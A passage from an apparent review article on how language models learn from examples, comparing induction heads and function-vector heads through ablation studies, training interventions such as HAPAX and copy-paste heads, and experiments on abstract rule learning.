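|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, repetition | 91.3 | 51.5 | 79.7 | 58.7 |
| Llama-3 8B, recursion | 91.5 | 52.9 | 84.6 | 58.9 |
| Llama-3 8B, centre-embedding | 80.4 | 50.7 | 71.5 | 52.3 |
| Llama-3 8B, word pairs | 99.4 | 69.4 | 98.3 | 82.2 |
| InternLM2-20B, repetition | 88.1 | 72.5 | 84.1 | 61.2 |
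| InternLM2-20B, recursion | 88.5 | 67.5 | 85.1 | 57.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, centre-embedding | 75.3 | 60.2 | 70.7 | 54.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 | 83.3 |

Disabling about 30 heads reduced Llama's accuracy on the letter tasks to near chance. Disabling only the top 1% of heads reduced its accuracy on repetition from 91.3% to 59.7%.

The same ablations also affected ordinary language tasks. On these tasks, Crosbie and Shutova measured the benefit of examples as accuracy with ten examples minus accuracy with none. When the task was to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, disabling the top 1% of heads in Llama removed 64% of this benefit, while disabling random heads removed 12%. On sentiment, disabling the top 1% removed 113% of the benefit, so Llama did worse with examples than without them. The exception was hate-speech detection, where the targeted ablation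 did not do much more harm than the random one.

The last column of the table comes from a narrower intervention. For the letter tasks, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads running but prevented them from attending to what had followed earlier labels, colons and line breaks. For the word pairs, they also blocked attention to words that had followed a word of the same category. In Llama, blocking attention did nearly as much damage to the letter tasks as disabling the heads. In InternLM, it did more damage than disabling them, possibly because a head's attention weights must still add up to 1. A blocked head has to attend to other tokens instead and may produce a misleading output, while the average output used to disable a head is fairly neutral.

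Crosbie and Shutova conclude that the heads depend on their induction pattern. But the blocked positions include the example labels, which are also the main input to FV heads. If some of the targeted heads were also FV heads, the block would have removed that input too. The experiment shows which positions these heads must read from, but not whether they copy a label or write a description of the task.

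The letter tasks also demand less abstraction than they seem to, because random strings seldom contain a repeated letter. About 79% of four-letter strings and 66% of five-letter strings have no repeats if the letters are drawn independently. A model that answered "Foo" whenever it saw a repeated letter would therefore get about 89% right on repetition and recursion, and 83% on centre-embedding. The intact Llama scored close to these figures. That could be a coincidence, but these results do not establish that the model distinguishes one pattern of roles from another. The word pairs are better evidence for abstract matching, and on them the targeted ablation still harmed Llama's performance far more than the random one did.

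### Sparing the heads that score high on both tests

FV heads tend to have fairly high induction scores, so disabling the top induction heads can also disable some FV heads. Yin and Steinhardt designed their experiment to separate the two effects. In each of twelve models, they ranked the heads by either induction score or FV score and disabled the top 1% to 20%, replacing each disabled head's output with its average over the task prompts. They then tested the model on 19 tasks that they had not used to find the FV heads, with 100 prompts per task. Each prompt contained ten examples and a new case. They compared the model's average accuracy with its accuracy when intact and when randomly chosen heads were disabled.

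They did this first on the plain rankings and then with what they call exclusion. With exclusion, they skipped any head in the top 2% by FV score when disabling induction heads, and any head in the top 2% by induction score when disabling FV heads. In Pythia 6.9B, which has 1,024 heads, disabling 5% means disabling 51 heads. With exclusion, the researchers skip the 20 protected heads and continue down the ranking until they have 51.

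| Heads disabled | Effect on few-shot accuracy |
|---|---|
| Induction heads, no exclusion | Falls more than with random heads |
| FV heads, no exclusion | Falls further still, especially in larger models |
| Induction heads, sparing the top FV heads | Falls about as much as with random heads in models above 1 billion parameters |
| FV heads, sparing the top induction heads | Still falls substantially |

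Without exclusion, the effects of the two ablations converged as the researchers disabled more heads. This is likely because most FV heads rank not far below the top induction heads, so disabling the top 20% of heads for induction probably disables most FV heads too.

Yin and Steinhardt conclude that heads that are both induction and FV heads caused most of the damage in the plain induction ablations. Larger models that keep their top FV heads can still learn from examples fairly well without many of their induction heads, but keeping the top induction heads does not protect a model that has lost its other FV heads. This asymmetry is the best evidence from ablation that the two kinds of head contribute differently to few-shot learning.

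The comparison favours FV heads in one respect. The FV score measures a head's effect on few-shot answers, which is almost exactly what the ablation measures, while the induction score measures only attention. Using new tasks for the ablation prevents a head from ranking high because of one particular task, but the two scores still measure different things. Ranking induction heads by their causal effect on copying would make the comparison more even.

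When Yin and Steinhardt disabled "non-induction" function vector (FV) heads, they excluded only the heads with the top 2% of induction scores. A typical FV head ranks just below that cutoff, so the heads they disabled still had higher induction scores than most heads in the model. Part of the damage could therefore come from losing whatever induction those heads perform.

### Why the two measures disagree

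The ranking was reversed for the token-loss difference, which Yin and Steinhardt measured on 10,000 texts from the Pile, a large collection used to train language models. In models with over 345 million parameters, disabling induction heads reduced the difference more than disabling FV heads did, though the gap between the two effects shrank as the models got larger. In the smallest models, disabling either type of head had little more effect than disabling random heads.

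They think earlier work credited induction heads with in-context learning mainly because of how it measured in-context learning. Copying earlier names and phrases makes tokens late in a text easier to predict but is often useless for few-shot tasks.

Because the token-loss difference subtracts the loss at a later token from the loss at an earlier one, it doesn't register damage that raises both equally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an intact model has a loss of 3.0 at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500, a difference of 0.4. If disabling the FV heads raises both losses by 0.3, the model predicts worse at both positions, but the difference is still 0.4. If disabling the induction heads raises the first loss by 0.05 and the second by 0.2, the difference falls to 0.25.

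Something like this happens in real models. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated the ablations with exclusion in three models they had trained on the same 100 billion tokens. One was an ordinary transformer with 3 billion parameters. Another was depth-grown, meaning it started training with four layers and grew as the researchers duplicated blocks of layers. The third was looped, so text passes through one block of layers twice.

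In all three models, disabling FV heads reduced few-shot performance more, and disabling induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more. Kapl and colleagues also measured the damage at each position in the text with 9% of the heads disabled. After the first few tokens, disabling FV heads did more damage, but that damage then stayed roughly level while the damage from disabling induction heads kept growing. In the grown and looped models, disabling induction heads eventually did more damage, but in the ordinary model FV heads mattered more even for late tokens. An effect on the token-loss difference therefore shows that a head's contribution grows with context, but not that late predictions depend on it most.

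The grown and looped models also lost more few-shot performance than the ordinary one when Kapl and colleagues disabled large numbers of induction heads. How much a model relies on its induction heads seems to depend on its architecture and training. They trained only one model of each type at each size, so it is uncertain how large these differences are.

Comparing damage between measures is also risky because the scores have to be put on a common scale. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) tried to test whether ablations damage two abilities of language models separately, but abandoned the test. A few ablations did so much more damage than the rest that the larger score dominated when the two were put on a common scale. Both scores also included the probability of the same target token. Yin and Steinhardt's argument avoids the scaling problem because it only requires ranking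 the two kinds of head within each measure.

Scale is another part of their explanation. In the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, disabling either kind of head had a similar effect on few-shot accuracy. In larger models, disabling FV heads lowered accuracy more than disabling induction heads, by a growing margin. Olsson and colleagues' causal evidence came from small models, where induction heads may matter more.

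But neither the measure nor scale can explain Crosbie and Shutova's results. They measured few-shot accuracy, and their models have 8 and 20 billion parameters, more than any that Yin and Steinhardt tested. The remaining explanation is the overlap between induction heads and FV heads, which Crosbie and Shutova did not control for. Nobody has repeated their experiment while leaving the overlapping heads intact, so it is unknown how much of the accuracy loss would remain.

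The tasks also differ. "Foo" and "Bar" have no meaning outside the prompt, so a model has to learn from the examples which label goes with which pattern and then produce one of the two. Spotting a repeated letter also involves matching tokens. Many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks instead rely on something the model already knows, such as the German for an English word, and the examples only have to indicate which kind of answer to give. Induction heads could matter for the first kind of task and hardly at all for the second, and an average over 19 tasks might not reveal this. Disabling induction heads in Llama-3 8B while sparing its FV heads, then testing the model on letters and word pairs, would separate this explanation from the overlap explanation.

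### Recalling a list in order

Induction heads should matter most when the task is to reproduce a sequence. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, using a method based on studies of human memory. They gave a list of 500 common words in random order, followed by one word from the middle of the list, to models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They then measured the probability of each of the other words in the list and averaged it over 5,000 reorderings, so that familiar word pairs would not affect the result.

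People who have just recalled a word tend to recall its neighbours next, on either side, whereas most of the models favoured only the word that had come immediately after it. In the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B, this word had a probability of about 4%. The probability fell to 1.4% when the researchers disabled the 100 heads with the highest induction scores, and rose to 6.9% when they disabled 100 random heads from outside the top 300. Llama-3.1 8B hardly favoured the following word even before any heads were disabled. In the base version of Gemma-2 9B, disabling random heads reduced the probability from 7.1% to 0.5%, nearly as much as disabling the heads with the highest induction scores, which reduced it to 0.2%.

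The effect was clearer in a few-shot task. Each prompt contained ten lists of 14 letters, with a copy after each of the first nine, and the model had to copy the tenth. The table shows how often the model, after recalling one letter, next produced the letter that followed it in the list.

| Model | Intact | 50 induction heads disabled | 50 random heads disabled | 100 induction heads disabled | 100 random heads disabled |
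|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, base | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.97 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

Disabling 50 induction heads did more damage than disabling 50 random heads in every model. Disabling 100 random heads was also highly damaging, and in the instruction-tuned Qwen it did more damage than disabling 100 induction heads. Results past that point provide little evidence of what induction heads in particular contribute.

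Bajaj and colleagues did not control for FV scores, so some of the heads they removed could have carried the instruction to repeat the list. Even so, their results are compatible with those of Yin and Steinhardt, because copying an arbitrary list requires the exact tokens in order, and a function vector for "repeat the list" does not contain them. Models also lose exact wording when researchers disable token induction heads. Together, these results suggest that large models still use standard induction heads to copy exact text, which few-shot tests seldom measure.

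### Does no drop mean no role?

Yin and Steinhardt leave open what the remaining induction heads do in a fully trained model. They do not claim that standard induction heads have no role in few-shot learning, although their results could be read that way. A small drop in accuracy supports that stronger conclusion only if nothing else could have hidden the heads' contribution.

The experiment could understate induction's contribution because the protected heads keep running while the researchers disable the other induction heads. The protected heads include any mixed heads, which score in the top 2% on both tests, and they might supply enough induction for a task that needs only a little. The experiment shows that models above 1 billion parameters can mostly do without the remaining induction heads, but not whether the mixed heads help through induction or through function vectors.

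The random baseline has a similar problem. If Yin and Steinhardt drew the random heads from the whole model, as their description suggests, ablating a random 20% would remove about a fifth of the top FV heads, or about four of the 20 in a model with 1,024 heads. The induction ablation with exclusion removes none of them. If it still reduces accuracy as much as the random ablation does, the induction heads may matter slightly more than ordinary heads. A fairer control would also exclude the top FV heads from the random sets.

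#### Redundant heads

If *D*(*S*) is the damage from disabling a set of heads *S*, two heads *a* and *b* that do the same work can give

$$D(\{a\}) \approx 0, \qquad D(\{b\}) \approx 0, \qquad D(\{a, b\}) \gg 0$$

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026), a different paper from the one on writers and cancellers, provides evidence of such redundancy. It uses a model's weights to estimate how strongly each head could influence each later one. The estimates divide most of GPT-2 small's 144 heads into five groups. One group of 30 contains all five heads that pass the usual behavioural test for induction.

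To measure copying, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 again. The copying gain is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second. Fixing the outputs of the five induction heads at their averages removed 60.8% of the gain. Doing the same to the whole group of 30 removed 94.7%, while random groups matched for the number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9%.

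Disabling every head that the behavioural test had identified left 39% of the copying gain. Most of that remainder depended on the other 25 heads, which had almost no effect when Wang disabled them individually. Wang describes them as redundant machinery. Some may not copy anything themselves, since the group would also include heads that supply information to induction heads, as previous-token heads do. Disabling the corresponding group also destroyed copying in six models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

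Yin and Steinhardt partly address this problem by disabling up to 20% of heads at once. In GPT-2 small that is 28 heads, almost as many as in Wang's group. But they choose heads by induction score, so a backup head with a low score would stay active. Wang's experiment measured only the copying of random tokens, and nobody has shown that low-scoring heads take over from induction heads in few-shot tasks.

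Removing more of a model can make the test less specific. Wang also deleted two directions from the residual stream that seemed critical for induction. In Pythia 6.9B, this removed 89.5% of the copying gain but also raised the loss on ordinary text by 8.6 nats. For comparison, guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats. The model had lost far more than its ability to copy, so a fall in few-shot accuracy after such a deletion could not be attributed specifically to the loss of induction.

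#### Compensation by other heads

Redundant heads do the same work whether or not an induction head is disabled. Other heads might instead change their output when the induction head is missing, because they read from a residual stream that no longer contains its output. A small drop in accuracy could then mean that these heads compensated for the loss, even though the model normally uses the induction head. None of these ablation studies tested for this. A direct test would record the remaining heads' outputs before and after the ablation and check whether any of them contribute more to the right answer. Restoring those heads' original outputs while the induction head stays disabled would then show how much of the accuracy comes from the change.

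The same effect could hide some of the damage from losing FV heads, so it does not by itself favour induction heads. It would affect the comparison only if models compensate better for losing one kind of head than the other.

#### How and where to disable a head

The ablation method seems unlikely to explain the main result, which also held when Yin and Steinhardt replaced the heads' outputs with zeros or with the outputs of other, randomly chosen heads. But the method can change the size of an effect. The preference for the next word fell less when Bajaj and colleagues made the targeted heads spread their attention evenly than when they removed the heads' contribution.

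The position of the ablation also matters. In their few-shot tests, Kapl and colleagues replaced a head's output only at the end of the prompt and while the model was generating its answer, so the head could still operate normally while the model read the examples. This suits FV heads, whose scores measure their effect at the last token, but it would miss any contribution an induction head makes by connecting tokens within the examples.

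#### Larger models

The largest model in Yin and Steinhardt's study has 7 billion parameters. Because the gap between the two kinds of head widened with model size, FV heads might be even more important in larger models. However, this extrapolates from three families of models, and one of the largest models, Llama 2 7B, had unusually low FV scores. Yin and Steinhardt suggest its architecture may be the reason but have not tested this. Kapl and colleagues tested newer models, but none above 3 billion parameters.

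Yang and colleagues did not disable the standard induction heads in Llama-3.1 70B. An ablation with exclusion in that model would show whether identity rules depend on symbolic heads as few-shot tasks depend on FV heads in smaller models. It would also have to leave the symbol abstraction heads intact, because they find repeated tokens within a line and so might share some properties with standard induction heads.

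## What training experiments show

Ablation shows which heads a trained model uses, but not how they developed. Induction heads and function-vector (FV) heads could do separate jobs in a trained model even if their development was linked. If learning to copy makes function vectors learnable, a model that never learned to copy would also struggle to learn tasks from examples. Researchers have looked for such a link by tracking heads through training and by changing the training itself.

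### Induction heads appear first

Yin and Steinhardt scored the heads of seven Pythia models at eight checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, after roughly 2 billion tokens, and their scores then levelled off or fell slightly. Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form after a similar number of tokens in their own models. FV heads appeared at about step 16,000, after roughly 34 billion tokens, and their scores kept rising until training ended.

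Few-shot accuracy began to rise around the time the induction heads appeared, long before the FV heads did, and kept rising gradually.

The training histories of individual heads suggest a closer connection between induction heads and FV heads. Many heads that became strong FV heads had high induction scores early in training, comparable to those of the heads that stayed induction heads. Their induction scores then fell while their FV scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed from an FV head into an induction head. The heads with the highest induction scores at the end of training had low FV scores throughout.

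The one-way pattern is partly due to timing. Hardly any head had a high FV score before step 16,000, so there were few FV heads that could have turned into induction heads. Heads were also sorted by their final scores, so an induction head that became an FV head counts as an FV head. The low FV scores of the final induction heads therefore don't show that induction heads rarely change. Eight checkpoints are enough to establish the order of events, but not to rule out that a head changed and changed back between two of them.

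### Two conjectures

Yin and Steinhardt offer two possible explanations. One is that induction heads are an early version of FV heads. Under this explanation, heads learn the simple copying mechanism first, which helps some of them develop the more complex FV mechanism, and those heads stop copying once the new mechanism works better.

The heads' histories during training are the best evidence for this stepping-stone conjecture. The conjecture also fits the ablation results, because removing induction heads with low FV scores has little effect on few-shot accuracy in the larger models, as expected if other heads now perform their function. Yin and Steinhardt add that FV heads form later and sit deeper in the network than induction heads. This is weak support, because a more complex mechanism would probably form later whether or not it grew out of a simpler one. The main evidence against the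 conjecture is that some FV heads have low induction scores throughout training, so they seem to form without passing through an induction phase.

The other conjecture is that FV heads combine induction with another mechanism. On this view, a head that seems to switch from induction to the other mechanism still does both, and its induction score falls because its attention pattern has to serve more purposes. This would explain why FV heads still have fairly high induction scores at the end of training.

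Yin and Steinhardt object to the second conjecture because removing FV heads without high induction scores still greatly reduces few-shot accuracy. If the combination mattered, removing those heads should do less damage. But many of the heads they removed still had fairly high induction scores, so these could have been mixtures too. The objection counts against the idea that FV heads need to be strong induction heads, but not against their performing some induction.

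Observation alone can't show whether function vector (FV) heads need induction heads in order to develop. Yin and Steinhardt suggested testing this by removing induction heads during training. If copying is a necessary step, FV heads should then form late, weakly or not at all.

### Training a model without pressure to copy

Induction heads are difficult to remove during training. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, first added a penalty for prefix matching. The penalty reduced that attention pattern, but the model still learned to copy by reading the same information from a neighbouring position. They also reset the weights of any head whose prefix-matching score went above 0.3, but a model with 160 million parameters then developed three times as many induction heads as it would have otherwise.

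They concluded that they had to remove the incentive to copy instead of the heads. Their method, HAPAX, takes its name from *hapax legomenon*, the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. It leaves a token out of the training loss if the same pair of tokens has already occurred in the context. The positions it leaves out are

$$\mathcal{M} = \{\, j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \text{ for some } i < j \,\}$$

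Suppose "Mrs" and "Dursley" are single tokens and a text contains "Mrs Dursley" twice. The second "Dursley" does not count towards the loss, because an induction head could have predicted it from "Mrs". The second "Mrs" does count, unless the same token came before "Mrs" both times. The model still receives the whole text as input.

The main comparison is between two models with 1 billion parameters and the same initial weights. Both were trained with the Pythia settings on 41.7 billion tokens from the Pile, but for one of them, HAPAX, 31.7% of those tokens were left out of the loss. Şahin and colleagues tested the models with five examples per prompt. The 34 "abstractive" tasks in the table are those where the answer isn't in the question, such as giving a country's capital, putting a verb in the past tense or translating a word into English.

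| Measure | Ordinary model | HAPAX model |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a repeated random sequence (step 5,000) | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Heads that ever exceed 0.8 on prefix matching, out of 128 | 12 | 1 |
| Choosing the first of three words | 94.9% | 19.1% |
| Average of 34 abstractive tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Same tasks, answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| Present to past tense | 55.3% | 78.2% |
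| Country to capital | 29.6% | 42.3% |
| Topic of a news story | 32.7% | 5.6% |

Copying fell sharply with HAPAX training, but the average score on abstractive tasks barely changed. The researchers also trained a control model for 5,000 steps, leaving out the same number of tokens as HAPAX but choosing them at random. The control model completed 93.5% of the repeated sequences, so copying fell because of which tokens HAPAX leaves out, not how many.

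Results varied widely between tasks. Of the 22 tasks with a statistically significant difference, HAPAX did better on 13 and worse on 9. It did much worse at classifying whole sentences or passages, where there are only a few possible answers and the right one has often appeared in the examples.

Şahin and colleagues therefore repeated the test with examples that never had the same answer as the final question. HAPAX then did better than the ordinary model on 26 of the 28 tasks where the two differed significantly. They conclude that part of the ordinary model's score comes from copying labels in the prompt. On the sentiment task, for example, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 64.6% to 2.7%.

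However, this second test favours HAPAX. If a task has only the labels "positive" and "negative" and the examples exclude the right one, every example shows the wrong label. A model that avoids repetition will then tend to answer correctly even if it hasn't learned the task. On sentiment, HAPAX's score rose from 17.4% to 36.8% when the examples excluded the right label, which better learning of the task can't easily explain.

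Tasks with many possible answers give a fairer comparison, because excluding the right answer from the examples hardly affects them. On four linguistic tasks (past tense, plurals, antonyms and synonyms), the ordinary model averaged 30.3% and HAPAX 39.8%. On translation, the ordinary model averaged 4.3% and HAPAX 6.1%, though these scores are too low to show much. Accuracy rose on most tasks when the researchers gave five examples instead of one, so the models were learning something from the examples and not only recalling facts.

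A pair of larger, 2.8-billion-parameter models, trained on 52.4 billion tokens, gave similar results. The ordinary model averaged 23.0% on the abstractive tasks and HAPAX averaged 25.2%. Şahin and colleagues repeated the 1-billion-parameter comparison with two other random seeds, using different hardware and numerical precision. The two ordinary models developed eight and nine strong prefix-matching heads, while the two HAPAX models developed one and two. When the examples excluded the right answers, both types of model scored below 3% until about step 3,000 and then improved together.

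That timing helps explain the early rise in Yin and Steinhardt's accuracy curves. Some tasks in their test have answers that appear in the prompt, so copying could help with them as soon as it developed. In the ordinary model trained for comparison with HAPAX, copying random tokens was the first ability to improve, and it improved just as the loss dropped sharply. So the rise in few-shot accuracy as induction heads formed need not mean that the heads gave the model a general ability to learn tasks.

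The token-loss difference jumped suddenly in the ordinary model, as it had for Olsson and colleagues, but worsened over training under HAPAX. When the researchers counted only texts in which induction could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token, the jump disappeared from the ordinary model, and the two models did not differ significantly. The jump that Olsson and colleagues took as a sign of in-context learning in general therefore seems to have been mostly a jump in copying.

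### What remains of the stepping stone

FV heads and concept induction heads both formed under HAPAX. As in ordinary models, disabling the FV heads damaged abstractive tasks more than disabling the heads with high prefix-matching scores. These results are strong evidence against the idea that FV heads can form only after a burst of induction heads.

It is weaker evidence against any role for induction, because HAPAX reduced copying without eliminating it. At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy on repeated random sequences was 66% below the ordinary model's. If the ordinary model's accuracy was still near 94%, the HAPAX model's was about 30%, higher than at step 5,000. One strong prefix-matching head also remained, which could have been enough for induction to play a role.

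Şahin and colleagues tried a stricter version that also leaves out pairs of tokens that only resemble an earlier pair, such as "National" with and without a space before it. This removed 52.5% of the tokens from the loss and reduced random copying by 89% compared with the ordinary model. The average on abstractive tasks fell to 10.9%, but the model still got 29.1% of capital cities right, almost the same as the ordinary model, and did better at translation. The model therefore still learned some tasks despite copying very little. The overall drop is hard to interpret because this version also discards much training signal unrelated to copying.

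The heads that remained in the main HAPAX model mostly did not behave like induction heads. Of the ten with the highest prefix-matching scores, six made the token they attended to less likely, compared with two of the top ten in the ordinary model. These heads have the attention pattern of induction heads but do not copy. FV heads might need only that attention pattern, because they also have to find the relevant items in earlier examples but do not output the items themselves. The HAPAX results do not rule out this version of the stepping-stone conjecture, or a version of the second conjecture in which FV heads combine an induction-like attention pattern with a different output. Testing either version would require tracking individual heads as a HAPAX model trains, to see whether those that become FV heads start with high prefix-matching scores.

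Another experiment suggests why some heads might be suited to both functions. Şahin and colleagues took the output of a layer containing previous-token heads from the ordinary model at step 5,000 and patched it into the same model before training. The highest prefix-matching score among the untrained later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The three heads that then scored highest were also among the top five in the finished model. The random starting weights seem to give certain heads a slight tendency to match prefixes, which training can strengthen. Such a head could first become an induction head and later an FV head because both functions require finding a matching item, rather than because learning the first helped it learn the second.

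With ordinary training, task learning may still depend on parts of the induction circuit. Disabling the two strongest previous-token heads brought the ordinary model's accuracy close to zero but reduced the HAPAX models' accuracy much less. Şahin and colleagues infer that HAPAX spreads in-context learning over more mechanisms. On this reading, heads often switch from induction to producing function vectors when induction is available, but models can also develop function vectors another way.

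### Adding copying to the training data

Extra copying might speed up task learning even if too little copying does not prevent it. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this by mixing short snippets into ordinary training text. Each snippet was 20 random tokens followed by the same tokens in the same order, in reverse order, or in one of the two orders at random. A snippet came before half of the ordinary texts at the start of training, and this proportion fell steadily to zero. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, using the same amount of computation with and without snippets.

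The snippets made little difference to 14 standard few-shot benchmarks. At 1 billion parameters, the best model trained with snippets averaged 24.3% and the model trained only on natural text averaged 24.2%. On 19 simpler tasks from Todd and colleagues' collection, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the largest model did clearly better when trained without snippets. At every size, the models trained on snippets were also worse at predicting ordinary text.

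Sabry and Belz's summary of their result, more induction activity without better few-shot learning, fits the two smaller model sizes better than the largest. With 0.5 billion parameters, eight of the heads they examined had a positive induction score in the best version with snippets, compared with seven without. With 1 billion parameters, six did with snippets and twelve without, so at that size the snippets did not add induction heads that then failed to improve few-shot learning.

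They also disabled the 2% of heads in each layer with the highest induction scores and, for comparison, the same number of random heads. The table shows the relative change in accuracy on the 19 simpler tasks for two of their training methods.

| Model size | Natural text: induction heads disabled | Natural text: random heads disabled | Repeated snippets: induction heads disabled | Repeated snippets: random heads disabled |
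|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

The models trained on natural text depended most on their top induction heads. Sabry and Belz suggest that early practice with snippets creates several heads that can do the same work, so losing some of them matters less. Disabling random heads in the smallest model produced a 17% improvement, which shows how noisy these figures can be. Sabry and Belz also chose the heads by induction score alone, so some may also have been FV heads. In addition, some of the tasks involve copying from the prompt.

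This experiment is less informative about the stepping-stone conjecture than HAPAX is, because induction heads could be necessary for FV heads to develop even if adding more of them doesn't help. Random snippets also exercise only literal copying, whereas repetition in natural text comes with grammar and meaning that FV heads may need in order to develop. The result is still evidence against the simple idea that a shortage of induction heads limits few-shot learning.

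### Moving copying out of the attention heads

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, gave models another way to copy. Their models have a "copy-paste head", which is not an attention head inside a layer but a second output next to the usual one. It selects an earlier position in the text and proposes the token there as the next token. The model's prediction is a mixture of the two outputs:

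$$p(v) = (1 - \lambda)\, p_{\text{vocabulary}}(v) + \lambda\, p_{\text{copy}}(v)$$

The model computes a new weight *λ* for each token, so it can copy a name when the name recurs and otherwise choose from its whole vocabulary. The training data has no labels showing when to copy.

In models with 1.7 billion parameters, Godey and Artzi counted the attention heads with an induction score above 0.3 on a repeated random sequence totaling 128 tokens. The ordinary models had 13 to 15 such heads and the copy-paste models had 4, but in the copy-paste models the new output did most of the copying. The copy-paste models that could attend to the whole context predicted the repeated half almost perfectly at every length tested, while the ordinary models got worse as the sequences grew longer.

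These models also did somewhat better on other tests. With full attention, the average over seven standard benchmarks rose from 62.5% to 63.1%. After further training on instructions, the average over tests of mathematics, programming and instruction-following rose from 24.2% to 26.4%. The models also became better at predicting tokens they did not copy. Godey and Artzi attribute most of the benefit to better training signals, which reach the rest of the network through the second output. When they blocked those signals, most of the benefit disappeared.

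The number of induction heads is therefore a poor guide to how well a model copies, let alone to its other abilities. But the copy-paste models copied better than ordinary models, so they are not examples of learning without copying. They could support a version of the conjecture in which the ability to copy matters but its location does not. Godey and Artzi analysed induction scores but not FV scores, so it is unclear whether FV heads form as usual in these models. Finding out which heads become FV heads when few heads ever work as induction heads would usefully complement HAPAX.

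HAPAX is the most direct of the three tests because it reduces copying directly and then checks for FV heads. Its results, along with the existence of FV heads that never score high on induction, make the strong form of the stepping-stone conjecture unlikely. The results are still consistent with the observation that many FV heads in ordinary models begin as induction heads.

### Learning abstract patterns from scratch

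All these models learned from ordinary text, which is too varied to show what produces a particular mechanism. Li and Webb trained small transformers only on abstract patterns. Their main model has the dimensions of the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers of 12 heads. Each prompt contains one complete pattern and the first two items of another. In "p q p x y", the rule is ABA, so the answer is "x". In "p q q x y", the rule is ABB, so the answer is "y". Each prompt uses new tokens and has no separators.

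Three early heads behaved like the symbol abstraction heads that form the first stage of the circuit in large language models. At the third item, they attended to the earlier item that matched it, and their outputs were similar for all prompts with the same rule, regardless of the tokens. Patching their outputs between prompts with different rules had the expected effect on the answer.

But Li and Webb found no symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads. In their account, the model applies the rule by rotating the residual stream vector at the last position. In the early layers, this vector holds both candidate answers, each in its own set of directions, but the output layer reads from only one set. If, for example, it reads from the directions that hold the B item, "y" is already in the right place under ABB, while under ABA the middle layers have to rotate the vector so that "x" ends up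 there.

To check this, Li and Webb trained a linear decoder on prompts with one rule to predict whether the first of the two candidates was the correct answer, then tested it on prompts with the other rule. The correct answer has the role A under ABA but the role B under ABB, so the test shows whether the decoder had learned to detect the role or the answer.

| Layer (counting from 0) | Decoder follows the role | Decoder follows the correct answer |
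|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 71% | 29% |
| 6 | 27% | 73% |
| 7 to 11 | 0% | 100% |

In the middle of the network, the vector evidently changes from representing roles to representing the answer. A plot of the vectors' movement from layer to layer also shows an arc, as expected from a gradual rotation. These results describe the change but don't identify the components that carry it out.

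The contrast with symbolic induction heads may also be smaller than it seems. Li and Webb found that changing the representation at the third item changes the answer at the last position, so at least one attention head must carry the rule from one to the other, directly or through the item in between. Such a head would do part of what a symbolic induction head does, but later layers would use its output to rotate the vector rather than to look up a token.

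### The flip rate

Li and Webb measured how far a model uses an abstract representation of the rule with what they call the flip rate. They averaged the residual stream at the third item over 1,000 ABA prompts and did the same for 1,000 ABB prompts made from the same tokens. The averages remove most of what is particular to individual tokens and leave a vector for each rule. In a new ABA prompt, they then replaced one rule vector with the other at every layer $\ell$:

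$$z_\ell \leftarrow z_\ell - \bar{z}^{\,ABA}_\ell + \bar{z}^{\,ABB}_\ell$$

The tokens in the prompt stay the same. If the model answers "x" to "p q p x y" before the change and "y" after it, the answer has flipped. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the model, after the change, gives the answer that the opposite rule requires. A rate of 100% means that the same vector switches the rule whatever the tokens are, and that later layers act on that vector.

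The table gives the flip rate for several kinds of training. The rows come from separate experiments, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| What varied | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary size (2 rules) | 0% with 50 tokens, 5% with 100, close to 100% with 500 or more |
| Number of rules (100 tokens) | 5% with 2 rules, 95% with 10 |
| Share of tokens tied to one role | 98% with none, close to 0% with all |
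| Number of training prompts (10,000 tokens) | Close to 0% with 200 prompts, 100% with 100,000 or more |
| Architecture (10,000 tokens) | 100% for a transformer, 100% for a network without attention |

More varied training data made models more likely to use an abstract rule, as the third row shows most clearly. If half of the tokens appear only as A during training and the other half only as B, a model can succeed by learning each token's role. All such models did nearly perfectly on new prompts that kept these roles, but their results differed when Li and Webb reversed the roles. Models with a vocabulary of 100 failed when every token had been tied to a role, while models with a vocabulary of 10,000 succeeded regardless of how many tokens had been.

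A model with a low flip rate may still develop an abstract rule later in training. With vocabularies of 50 and 100 tokens, the flip rate rose sharply long after the models had reached high accuracy. Li and Webb infer that the models first rely on token statistics and later replace them with symbolic mechanisms. Model size also affects the flip rate. With 50 tokens, a transformer with two layers and half a million parameters already had a flip rate of 96% when it first solved the task. The larger model solved the task much sooner, but with a flip rate of 0%. Li and Webb suggest that the small model lacked the capacity for the statistical solution.

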